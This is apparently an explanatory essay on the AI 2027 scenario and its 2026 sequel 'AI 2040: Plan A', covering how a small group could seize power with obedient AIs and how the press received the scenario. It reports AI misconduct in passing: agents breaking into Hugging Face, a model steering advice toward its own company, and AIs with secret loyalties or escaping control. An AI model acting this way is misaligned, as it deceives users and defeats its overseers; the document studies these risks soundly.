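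The 23% combines nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question up like this makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it doesn't add evidence, and it can hide how uncertain the answer is. To take an invented example, suppose a route needs three things to happen, and somebody guesses 40%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to 6%. If each guess is ten points too low, the answer is 12%, and if each is ten points too high, it is about 2.4%, a fivefold difference. This helps explain why nonplus describes the ranges around the estimates as wide, and why the 23% is best read as "a serious possibility, probably less than even".

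It is tempting to set this figure beside the AI Futures Project's and conclude that the risk has grown, or that nonplus is more worried. The differences in what they measure are too large for that:

| | A CEO becomes dictator | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate** | 2% to 20% | About 23% |
| **Date** | October 2025 | November 2026 |
| **Assumes** | No AI takeover | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |
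| **Who counts** | One company head | Any very small group, including heads of government |
| **Source of the spread** | Several people who disagree | One person who is uncertain |

The Slowdown ending shows how much the definitions matter. If the Oversight Committee kept its power permanently, the outcome would count towards the 23%, because the committee's ten to twenty members are under nonplus's limit of 25. It wouldn't count towards the 2% to 20%, because no one member rules the others. A future without superintelligence could satisfy the AI Futures Project's condition, since no AI would have taken over, but nonplus excludes it.

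Converting nonplus's figure into an overall probability therefore takes two more guesses. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. The chance of a human takeover outside those conditions would have to be added to that.

The fairest comparison is between the 2% to 20% range and nonplus's estimate of 8% for company leaders alone. The 8% falls within that range, which is weak support for both estimates, because the range covers most answers a thoughtful person might give and people in this small field read each other's work.

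The 2026 forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher estimate, putting the chance that the current trajectory leads by default to stable autocracy at more than 50%. It argues from a simulation in which AI displaces workers too quickly for public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure to correct. Under the base assumptions, the time for intervening ends around 2027. An autocracy can have many more than 25 people in charge, so this estimate covers a wider set of outcomes than nonplus's. The author also expects the post to be wrong in specific ways.

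## How did the authors turn the warning into a proposal in AI 2040?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting events. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Four of AI 2027's five authors wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The fifth, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author. Much of the plan aims to stop a small group from controlling the AIs. Its opening describes AI 2027 more harshly than the team did when it published that scenario.

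### Two bad endings

In April 2025 the team presented the Slowdown ending as the more hopeful of the two, but left open whether the Oversight Committee would give up its power. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project began Plan A by saying it had predicted that the race to superintelligence would result in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Alexander's essay on the new scenario, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), shortens this to "oligarchy or extinction".

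The new wording makes the forecast stronger, because a committee that might still give up its power hasn't concentrated it irreversibly. "Predicted" is also a strong word for an ending that the team thought would take a lot of luck.

The new wording has some basis in AI 2027, where the committee could probably keep its power if it wanted to. But this supports a narrower claim, that a few people will get to decide whether their power becomes permanent, and AI 2027 did not predict what they would decide.

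### A few months alone with superintelligence

The introduction to Plan A argues that power will concentrate even if the companies align their AIs. A tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present them with options for what to do next, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

Suppose a company gets superintelligence four months before its nearest rival, and its chief executive asks the AI for advice. He could keep selling access to his products, hand control to the government, or let the AI quietly sabotage the rival's data centres. If he shows restraint and keeps selling access, the rival will have its own superintelligence four months later and face the same choice. Kokotajlo made this point about countries in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview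 recorded in late July 2026. He thinks a country with a temporary lead would have a "pressing reason" to destroy its competitors, because they would otherwise catch up.

This argument relies on fewer political events than AI 2027, where the Oversight Committee got its power through a defence contract, a theft, a leaked memo and a forced merger. A reader could doubt any of these. The new argument only requires somebody to finish first, but it depends more on how much an AI could accomplish in a few months. The AI Futures Project writes that it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead. That is consistent with the argument if the lead is too short for careful safety work but long enough for conquest, which is a judgment about the speed of AI progress and could be wrong.

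The team's best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand all this and carry on anyway. Each may think he is the lesser evil and would use the power responsibly, unlike China's leader Xi Jinping or the other chief executives. The team agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but refuses to recommend a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship.

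This is a guess about private motives, and the team presents it as one. It fits the old OpenAI email in which Sutskever recalled the founders' fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis. It would also explain why sincere people might race. If four executives each believe the other three are worse, at least three of them are wrong, but all four have a reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time for alignment. An executive who reasons this way might still welcome a slowdown that bound everyone. Kokotajlo noted in September that Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but added that they hadn't meaningfully done it yet.

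### The second of five problems

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that five problems with superintelligence worry his team most. In ascending order of concern, they are misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, job losses, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control of the AIs. He ranks loss of control highest because he thinks it is more likely than not if the race continues. In that case, concentrated power matters less because the people at the top wouldn't be in charge. He made a similar point in an earlier interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, where he asked who gets to choose the AIs' values and answered "nobody", because alignment is unsolved.

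His host, Luisa Rodriguez, said that many people don't find concentration of power intuitive and asked for examples. He began with elections, saying that by 2028 a large share of voters may get their news through AI systems. He cited a recent experiment in which Anthropic's Claude helped people choose between a job they were passionate about and a better-paid one. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when that job was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI, and was more likely to find research supporting that choice. The effect was small, but a company could apply a similar bias to millions of conversations about politics and plausibly deny that it had meant to.

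His second example was money, which already buys influence and could flow to one to three companies as they take over most jobs. The third was the military, where hard power would pass to the AIs, as it does in AI 2027. He thought this was a couple of years away on the current path.

### Publishing the research

Plan A's main protection against hidden control is what the team calls total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they develop frontier AIs, including algorithms, code and training records. They would keep the model weights and much of the training data secret, and ordinary customers' conversations would stay private.

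The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, divides data centres into two types. Those that serve customers would run only approved models, while those that do research would log their activity under US and Chinese monitoring. Anyone could request information from the logs, except protected material. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the research centres to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

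In AI 2027, only a small circle at OpenBrain and in the executive branch knows what Agent-2 can do. Under Plan A, legislators, judges, journalists and rival engineers could all find out. The Oversight Committee would also have to change its Spec in public. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredients list on food. Shoppers who read it may still choose badly, but they don't have to rely on the company's claim that the food is healthy.

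The team thinks publication would practically eliminate secret loyalties, unless the American and Chinese governments colluded to hide them. Publication would have foiled the plot in the team's CEO scenario, which relied on a private assistant without logs. But it might not have exposed everything the committee did, such as the secret instructions in OpenBrain's 2028 chatbot. Outsiders could have found these in the training records if the company had trained them into the model, but might have missed them if it had added them afterwards in a customer-serving data centre.

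Publishing the Spec also does little about open control. If the Spec told the AIs to obey the committee, everybody could read that instruction, but somebody would still have to make the committee change it. Publication would help because Congress would learn of the instruction in 2027, when human soldiers could still enforce a law.

### Letting others catch up

Plan A would allow dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. They could copy the published methods, and a limit on the pace of AI research would stop the leader from getting far ahead again. Kokotajlo calls this a separate principle but says it follows from the other two.

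In AI 2027, by contrast, the November merger leaves a committee with the only large group of aligned AIs. If there had been dozens of comparable developers, the committee would have had one group of AIs among many, and other people could have used theirs to check what it was doing. People could also have asked a foreign AI who was on the committee. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* adds that competing companies would have a commercial reason to give users firmer control over their AIs.

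The rivals could still join forces, as OpenBrain's rivals did. Kokotajlo admits that several AI powers might end up as an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". Spreading the companies across countries reduces this risk, because an American president can't use the Defense Production Act to buy out a firm in Seoul or Paris, though he could still use it at home. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that Plan A's list of alternatives leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. The omission is odd, since AI 2027 had described a president doing something very close to that.

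Power would also remain uneven. America would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power, which determines how many AIs a country can run.

### Making progress reversible

A slowdown creates a new danger because companies keep building data centres during it. If computing power doubled every year, a country that broke the deal after seven years could race with 128 times the computing power it had at the start. Kokotajlo expects an increase of 10 to 100 times, which would make the next race faster than the one the deal had stopped.

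Plan A therefore makes sure that data centres built after the deal can be destroyed if the deal collapses. Each country could hold an off-switch for the other's new centres. Or the two countries could build their new centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

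In the Slowdown ending, the United States and China make their bargain very hard to undo, which is almost the reverse of Plan A. Under Plan A, a committee that tried to use its AIs against China could have lost most of its computing power in a day. Americans would have gained less protection, since the Chinese government would decide whether to cut off that computing power. If the committee had quietly subverted democracy at home while keeping the deal with China, Beijing would have had no obvious reason to cut it off.

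Part of the plan is irreversible. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that once people are very certain the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but if one of them attempted a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to help. That would stop a general or president who openly broke the law, but it might not stop a group like the Oversight Committee, which gained power by amending a contract.

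### Money, advice and lie detectors

Kokotajlo also described supporting measures to 80,000 Hours. Governments would limit the growth of computing power and robots to one doubling a year and share the proceeds through a citizens' dividend, which he says would spread economic power. The dividend would spread wealth, but only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs in 2036–37, and a government that pays the dividend could threaten to withhold it.

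He also wants voters to have honest AI advisers that are good at forecasting, so that voters can tell they are losing power while they can still act. Published training and many competing advisers would make it much harder to hide restrictions like those on the phone adviser in the Slowdown ending. Plan A would also ban AIs with superhuman persuasion.

Lie detectors arrive in the scenario in the mid-2030s. Voters use them to test politicians' promises, but a ruler could also use them to find and purge potential whistleblowers. Kokotajlo worries that if governments banned them, a secret military project might build them anyway, and then only the powerful would have them. He would prefer many independent companies to develop the technology.

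### Two governments instead of one committee

Rodriguez asked whether publishing everything would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. Kokotajlo said he didn't think it was enough. He called publication and diffusion the most important measures to get right first. He said the plan would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives, though not less concentrated than it is today.

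Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and check that the others were keeping to the deal, with no single global regulator. But the United States and China would run the system. Alexander says other countries would eventually join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. That is more than most of them get in AI 2027, but countries such as Brazil or Nigeria would still depend on two governments for permission to build AI.

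The writer Ramez Naam called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and said its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and privacy. He granted that the team means to prevent authoritarianism. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that free countries have accepted many restrictions, from income tax reporting to the Covid lockdowns, without becoming dictatorships. Mowshowitz also accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a world in which unrestricted AI causes no serious harm.

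The second reply is fair if superintelligence is close. The first is weaker, because most Covid rules ended after a few years, while the controls in Plan A would last at least a decade and cover a technology that could replace soldiers and officials. A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* suggested that governments may already have powers as great as those the plan would give them. If so, the deal adds less danger than Naam fears, but it also does little to remove the existing danger.

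Under Plan A, any one of perhaps two to five powers could shut down advanced computing for everybody, including itself. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this much safer than a pause button that lets the same few powers cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves. He also criticises opponents of the plan who fear government control but don't seem to think superintelligence itself would concentrate power. He is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon, and would side with the critics if he were confident that it wasn't.

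Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A as written but wants people to consider it seriously. He accepts that it carries "obvious dangers from centralization and expansion of government power". He thinks the alternative is that people and companies hand over more and more decisions to AIs to keep up with competitors, until the AIs are in control, rather than a free society with no one in control. This is a good reason to want some collective control, but it doesn't show that two governments should have so much of it.

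China might not agree to the deal. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Yishan, who thinks China would accept equality with America in AI but not an agreement that enshrines American superiority. Kokotajlo regards the shared algorithms as a serious concession to China and is open to further bargaining over the rest. The American advantage in computing power is one of the main concentrations of power the deal would leave in place, and if Yishan is right, it is also an obstacle to the deal.

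### Is it safe to spread the technology?

The more people know how to build powerful AI, the harder it is to stop a reckless or malicious group from doing so. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* at the Alignment Forum worried that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Keeping new weights secret wouldn't prevent this.

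The team considered two more secretive arrangements. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* includes rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the research** | Almost anyone | Researchers and auditors on a secure site; outsiders get edited reports | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out |
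| **Share that leaks** | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% |
| **Informed public debate on safety** | Yes | Depends on the editing | No |

The team chose the leakiest option because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Under filtered transparency, for instance, American companies might all train the same political bias into their AIs. US auditors might miss the bias, or share it and not care, and the Chinese auditors might be too busy to catch it. The team also thinks algorithms are extremely hard to keep secret anyway, so it relies mainly on slowing the discovery of dangerous new ones. It admits it has no expertise in security and invites people who do to make better estimates.

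These estimates make the choice closer than it first appears. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half of all algorithmic progress, mostly through what researchers remember, and full publication would leak perhaps another 20 percentage points. That may well be worth accepting if full publication prevents a secret loyalty in every major AI. For someone who worries mainly about terrorists and secret projects, algorithmic security would reduce leaks much more, but its auditors would be another small group that everyone else had to trust.

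*Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees that publication would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The employee therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo would be very happy with auditors who could verify what companies told them, but he prefers publication because governments or companies could corrupt a few auditors more easily than they could silence every rival, academic and critic.

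### Davidson's objection

According to Mowshowitz, Tom Davidson, the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, worries about "dry tinder", the chips that pile up during a slowdown and could feed a much faster race if the deal collapsed. This bears on power because whoever broke the deal first could gain a larger lead than anybody would have had in the original race. The team's answer is the plan to destroy the new data centres. That plan works only if the off-switches work and a leader is willing to use them while the other side is still denying that it has broken the deal.

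On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Kokotajlo discussed Davidson's feedback and explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. In July, the authors' estimates for something like Plan A had ranged from 5% to 20%. They put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. Kokotajlo compared this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but still thinks Plan A is the least bad plan he knows of.

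### The Senate testimony

People summarising Plan A can easily leave out concentration of power. Mowshowitz listed the five points he expected most people to discuss, such as a slowdown and a deal with China, but none was about who controls the AIs. Axios did mention the aim of spreading power across more companies and countries.

Kokotajlo did not mention coups, secret loyalties or a small group commanding obedient AIs in his five-minute spoken statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The hearing, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies were racing to automate AI research, that AIs already pursue goals nobody gave them, and that people were losing the ability to notice.

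He recommended much more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it only six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from the race to automate research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to around 10%. Both measures resemble parts of Plan A that are also meant to limit concentrated power, but he defended them to the senators mainly as protection against misaligned AIs.

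Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also reported that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted AI companies to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Kokotajlo had five minutes at a hearing about agents that had escaped their developers' control, so he had good reason to concentrate on the problem he ranks first. He also asked the US government to intervene, but did not discuss what would stop officials from using that authority to take control of the AIs.

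## What did readers, reviewers and the press take from the scenario?

Most people who know AI 2027 probably know it from a short account, and short accounts usually leave out the Oversight Committee. Press summaries focus on extinction and how soon it might come. Readers who disagreed with the scenario mostly argued about its dates and about China. Vice President Vance also brought up the race with China when he mentioned having read the scenario.

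### How many people it reached

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also went on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The website figure includes everyone who visited, however little they read.

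A film retelling the scenario, Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), reached far more people. 80,000 Hours released it in July 2025 and recommended it to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), which argued that the broader public should join the conversation. The producers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by December (Messinger, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, 2025) and more than 10 million by March 2026 (Messinger and Floyd, *New Video*, 2026). When Kokotajlo appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host played the film's audio to summarise Kokotajlo's forecast.

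People watched for about 1.4 million hours in total. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes, or 29% of the film, so many viewers must have left before either ending. Messinger thinks an hour of viewing could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that scale, the total equals between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. Because that range is so wide, the audience figures are good evidence that the story spread, but not that people understood it.

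Messinger attributes the film's success partly to its presenter, its production quality and people's desire to know how a story ends. The topic probably helped too, since a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was also unusually popular for its channel.

### What the White House took from it

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, the same month he interviewed Kokotajlo. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117* reproduces the passages on AI from the Vance interview. Vance wasn't very worried about jobs. He was worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, bank accounts that could no longer be kept secure, and AI-related trouble in space that might disable communications. He then mentioned that he had read Kokotajlo's paper but hadn't listened to the podcast.

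Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance's fear was about a foreign government controlling the AIs. He said nothing about a small group of Americans controlling them, even though a character who holds his office wins the presidency in the Slowdown ending while refusing to explain who is on the committee.

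Vance's silence is weak evidence of what he noticed in the scenario. Yglesias (2025), in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, points out that Douthat set existential risk aside when he asked about AI's downsides. Douthat also excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario" from his question about a pause. Vance therefore had little reason to bring up extinction, and nobody asked him about the committee.

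Readers disagreed about whether Vance's answer was good news. One critic of the scenario took it as proof that the story had failed, because it left a powerful reader thinking about a Chinese victory instead of safety. Another reader replied that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so getting a Vice President not to reject a pause outright was a remarkable result for one piece of writing. Mowshowitz was also encouraged. He thought Vance was open to a pause if China joined, and called that an acceptable opening bid.

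The second reader is probably right that Vance's worry about China didn't come from AI 2027. But officials and executives in the Race ending act on the same argument Vance made against pausing, and keep using Agent-4 because they are afraid of losing their lead. Someone who finds that argument convincing can read the scenario as a reason to develop AI faster.

Vance became more concerned about AI in 2026, for a reason that had little to do with the scenario. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces the change to a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found flaws easily in some of the world's best-protected software. In April he called the heads of the leading companies and told them they all needed to work together. His concern about Mythos fits the worry about cybersecurity he had expressed a year earlier.

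Another White House reader, the senior policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, seems to have cared most about the date. He felt misled when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date in 2025, according to the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complains that Washington had built its AI policy on a fantasy about imminent superhuman AI. He had previously described such scenarios as practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that the technology is close. His confidence that it wasn't close looks less justified now that the team has moved its forecasts earlier again in 2026.

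### How summaries describe the endings

Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, told newsletter readers that the scenario leads to one of two futures. Either superintelligence is "tamed to our service" and every part of society changes, or it escapes human control, and he referred readers to the *Terminator* films for the consequences. He opened his interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), by asking whether people would merge with a machine god or be destroyed by their own creation.

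In the Slowdown ending, the AI serves ten to twenty people, who might use it to serve everyone else. A reader who has seen only Douthat's sentence in the newsletter would miss most of the problem with this ending, because the word "our" would lead them to assume that humanity as a whole is in charge once the AI is under control.

In *Superintelligence soon*, a July 2026 piece in his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, Pethokoukis (2026) described both endings. In the first, a bioweapon kills everyone. In the second, a committee from the company and the government controls the AI and brings in an age of wonders, but he added that the committee could use loyal AIs to stay in power in what is basically a dictatorship. The same month, Semafor reduced the team's prediction to "Humanity doesn't make it".

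The table compares nine short descriptions of AI 2027, all in English and none by the AI Futures Project. They include an AI-written abstract of Floyd's film, the opening of the blog review *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), and an automatic summary under a post by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. The selection favours pieces that sum up the scenario in a few lines, so it isn't a random sample. The answers cover only those lines, because many people read no further.

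| | Extinction | How soon or how fast | Race with China | A few people in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary under Manuel's post, 2025** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Douthat's newsletter, May 2025** | Hinted | Yes | No | No |
| **Douthat's interview, May 2025** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Abstract of Floyd's film, July 2025** | No | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms |
| **Marcus, 2025** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
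| ***The AI 2027 Scenario*, January 2026** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Axios, July 2026** | No | No | No | No |
| **Semafor, July 2026** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Pethokoukis, July 2026** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the committee |

Six of the nine mention or hint at humanity's destruction, and six mention how soon or how fast things happen. Only Pethokoukis mentions the committee. The abstract of Floyd's film lists "extreme concentration of power" among the world's most pressing issues, along with loss of control and racing, but doesn't connect it to either ending.

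Semafor's summary is accurate for one of the scenario's two endings. It describes what the team expects if AI progress "continues unchecked", and in the Race ending OpenBrain carries on and everyone dies. But the summary implies that slowing down would solve the problem, whereas the slowdown in the other ending leaves the committee in charge.

By July 2026 the authors were giving both outcomes equal weight. Plan A begins by restating the earlier prediction of extinction or irreversible concentration of power. When Semafor and Axios reported on Plan A, their one-sentence summaries of that prediction left out concentration of power. Semafor mentioned only extinction, and Axios wrote only that the 2025 report had predicted "dire outcomes", though it did list concentrated AI power among the problems that a slowdown might reduce.

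Pethokoukis, who is critical of the project, gave the fullest description of the nine. He finds the economics of Plan A so implausible that he is inclined to dismiss the rest of it.

### What readers argued about

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Manuel called AI 2027 the best-researched report he knew of on a plausible AI risk scenario, and suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics. His post drew three comments: a request for good critiques, an offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and the automatic summary. None was about which people would control the AIs. The summary mentions the shrinking number of human managers at OpenBrain, but only to explain how Agent-4 gains influence over the company.

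The authors also held a public question session after the launch. No thread began with a question about who would command an obedient superintelligence. Readers in nine of the threads asked about topics such as the logo, the limits of current AI designs, whether funding might run out, how fast the economy could grow, and why computer hardware improves so slowly in the story when robots improve so fast. One asked why people who believed all this weren't organising terrorism against AI researchers.

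The closest anyone came was a reader's suggestion, in the thread about terrorism, that sabotaging AI projects might look sensible to a nuclear power about to be shut out of global governance. This considers the Slowdown ending from the point of view of countries such as France or India, whose governments would have no seat on the committee. Nobody on the team took it up in the discussion that followed.

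None of these twelve comments and threads was mainly about human control of the AIs. Twelve is a small number, though, and the subject did come up elsewhere, in the complaint that the scenario buries an AI company's path to world domination and in readers' questions about the team's later story of a chief executive who becomes a dictator. Readers seem willing to discuss the subject when it is part of the main plot.

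Longer reviews focused on other issues. According to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions, the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated China, the likely public anger at AIs that can hack on their own, and the gap between passing tests and doing useful work. Many others shared the doubts about China, and the team promised a fuller defence of its view that America would stay ahead.

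MIRI's reviewer stressed that the scenario shows how events could plausibly move fast, and that nobody involved seemed to expect them to move quite that fast. The reviewer also argued that if companies can already do useful alignment work on existing models, they don't need to rush ahead to see what the dangers look like. The review therefore recommends planning for a world that has successfully paused AI, where people would have to deal with climate change and geopolitical instability without a superintelligence to do it for them.

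The film's viewers left about 35,000 comments. Most of the feedback was positive, and 97% of those who rated the film liked it. According to Messinger, the complaints were that it was alarmist or too speculative, trusted AI's abilities too much, and framed events as America against China. Messinger mentions no complaint that the film neglected the danger of a small ruling group.

Several people reported feeling helpless. In the question session, a reader said that most of the people he knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair", and asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. A viewer of the film felt a similar dread and wanted later videos to suggest what people could do. The team told the reader that one of its next projects would be a set of recommendations for governments and companies, and Plan A followed in July 2026.

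In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to clear up confusion about how its timelines had changed since AI 2027. A reader who thinks the team promised superintelligence in 2027 could decide that the whole scenario has failed if the year passes without it. The claim about the committee is harder to test, because it applies only if somebody first builds an AI that obeys.

### Why the committee drops out

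Part of the reason is where people read the story. Kokotajlo copied only the first half to the forum LessWrong and urged people to read the rest on the website. Manuel's post reproduced Kokotajlo's introduction and the same half. Anyone who read only those versions would have seen the Oversight Committee created but not what it became. Both endings come later, as do the passages on power grabs and on who rules the future. Even on the website, those two passages were collapsed.

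The ending in which everyone dies is also easier to summarise, so a reporter with room for only one sentence will nearly always choose it. To describe the other ending, a journalist has to explain that the AI obeys a committee, that life is wonderful, and that the committee may or may not end democracy.

The authors' own emphasis probably contributed. Alexander raised the risk of concentrated power on launch day, but Kokotajlo, who gave most of the interviews, considers loss of control the greater danger. A listener could reasonably conclude that misalignment is the more urgent problem and that the committee's power can be dealt with later.

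In May 2025 Kokotajlo warned people not to count on a future in which robots do all the work and humans sip margaritas, because it depends on the robots' owners being willing to share. Mowshowitz agreed and listed many other ways things could go wrong. One was a superintelligence that satisfies "only a small group" of people with bad values, which he listed after AIs that pursue their own goals and AIs that compete with each other for resources.

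In 2026, Semafor's reporter asked whether a more optimistic message would work better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the team had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and would probably annoy a lot of people with "clumsy framing". He hoped savvier people would turn the ideas into something more compelling. The scenario's treatment of the committee arguably has the same weakness, because it analyses the committee at length but never gives it a memorable name or scene.

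### What a survey would have to measure

No published survey appears to have asked readers or AI safety researchers whether AI 2027 changed which risks they worry about. Messinger writes that the 80,000 Hours video team lacks good data on who is watching and whether the film changes what they do, and calls this the team's biggest open question. The available evidence is anecdotal. For example, someone who interviews important people remarked that AI 2027 was the one thing that had cut through.

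Comments and reviews are a poor guide to what readers took from the scenario, partly because people tend to post when they disagree. A researcher who found the timelines too short had a reason to comment, but one who agreed with the passage on power grabs might have changed what she worked on without posting about it. Summaries are limited too, because they show what editors and bloggers thought worth repeating, which may differ from what they themselves remembered.

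A good survey would have asked the same researchers, before and after AI 2027 was published in April 2025, how they ranked an AI takeover against a seizure of power by people. It would then have compared those who had read the scenario with those who hadn't. Suppose the share who ranked human power grabs first rose from 10% to 25% among readers and from 10% to 20% among non-readers. Ten points of the readers' 15-point increase would probably have come from something other than AI 2027, and the other five might reflect differences between people who choose to read a long scenario about AI and those who don't.

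## Did AI 2027 cause the rise in concern about AI-enabled coups?

AI 2027 probably did not cause the rise in concern about AI-enabled coups, at least among people who already worked on AI safety. The concern is older than the scenario, and later work on coups relies mostly on the Forethought report, which came out twelve days after AI 2027. The scenario did expose far more people to the idea, though in a form that was easy to miss, and it gave later writers a setting they could reuse.

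If AI 2027 had caused much of the rise, we would expect concern to have grown after it was published in April 2025, most of all among its readers. We would also expect later writers on coups to cite the scenario or borrow from it, some researchers to say it changed their minds, and other causes to explain the rise less well than the scenario does. None of this would be conclusive, since writers often cite work they already agreed with, and people forget what persuaded them.

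There are signs that concern has risen, but nobody seems to have measured it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem for people choosing careers, places it among the world's most pressing problems. Its author, Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the Forethought report, knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

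Part of the rise may also be a change in vocabulary. Hadshar sees no clear distinction between humans and AIs concentrating power, because many scenarios involve some of both. A researcher who always thought of AI takeover as one kind of power concentration could start writing about coups without changing her views.

### What insiders already feared

Ilya Sutskever wrote his email about an "AGI dictatorship" in September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control the company. He worried that one of them, Elon Musk, might become a dictator.

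The email became public in late 2024, and Kokotajlo and Lifland quote it in a note to AI 2027. The note supports a line in the story where the AI Futures Project writes that insiders have discussed seizing the world with AI "behind closed doors for at least a decade". The scene is set in November 2027, ten years after the email, so the email alone just about supports the claim.

The AI Futures Project discussed the email again in its later story about a chief executive who becomes dictator, adding that OpenAI chose a nonprofit structure partly to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship. If so, OpenAI's founders had this danger in mind when they designed the company, years before anyone drafted AI 2027.

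The email is weaker evidence about safety researchers. The founders feared particular people, a rival and each other, and said so in private. A researcher outside OpenAI could have worked on misalignment throughout those years without hearing about their fears.

But there was also a small body of published research. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote in 2020 about the long-term danger of malevolent people gaining power. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined in *AGI and Lock-in* how advanced AI could let a regime preserve itself more or less indefinitely. The AI Futures Project links to that essay where it explains that the Oversight Committee could probably make its power permanent.

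### Twelve days in April

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025, and Davidson and colleagues published their report on 15 April. Twelve days is too short to research and write a report of that length, so it can't have been a response to the published scenario. The scenario didn't begin as a response to the report either, since Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024.

The two groups did know each other's work, however. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project thanks Finnveden and Hadshar, two of the report's three authors, and William MacAskill, another Forethought researcher, for reviewing the scenario. Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, isn't listed, but he may still have reviewed it, since hundreds of people did and only those who agreed to be named appear.

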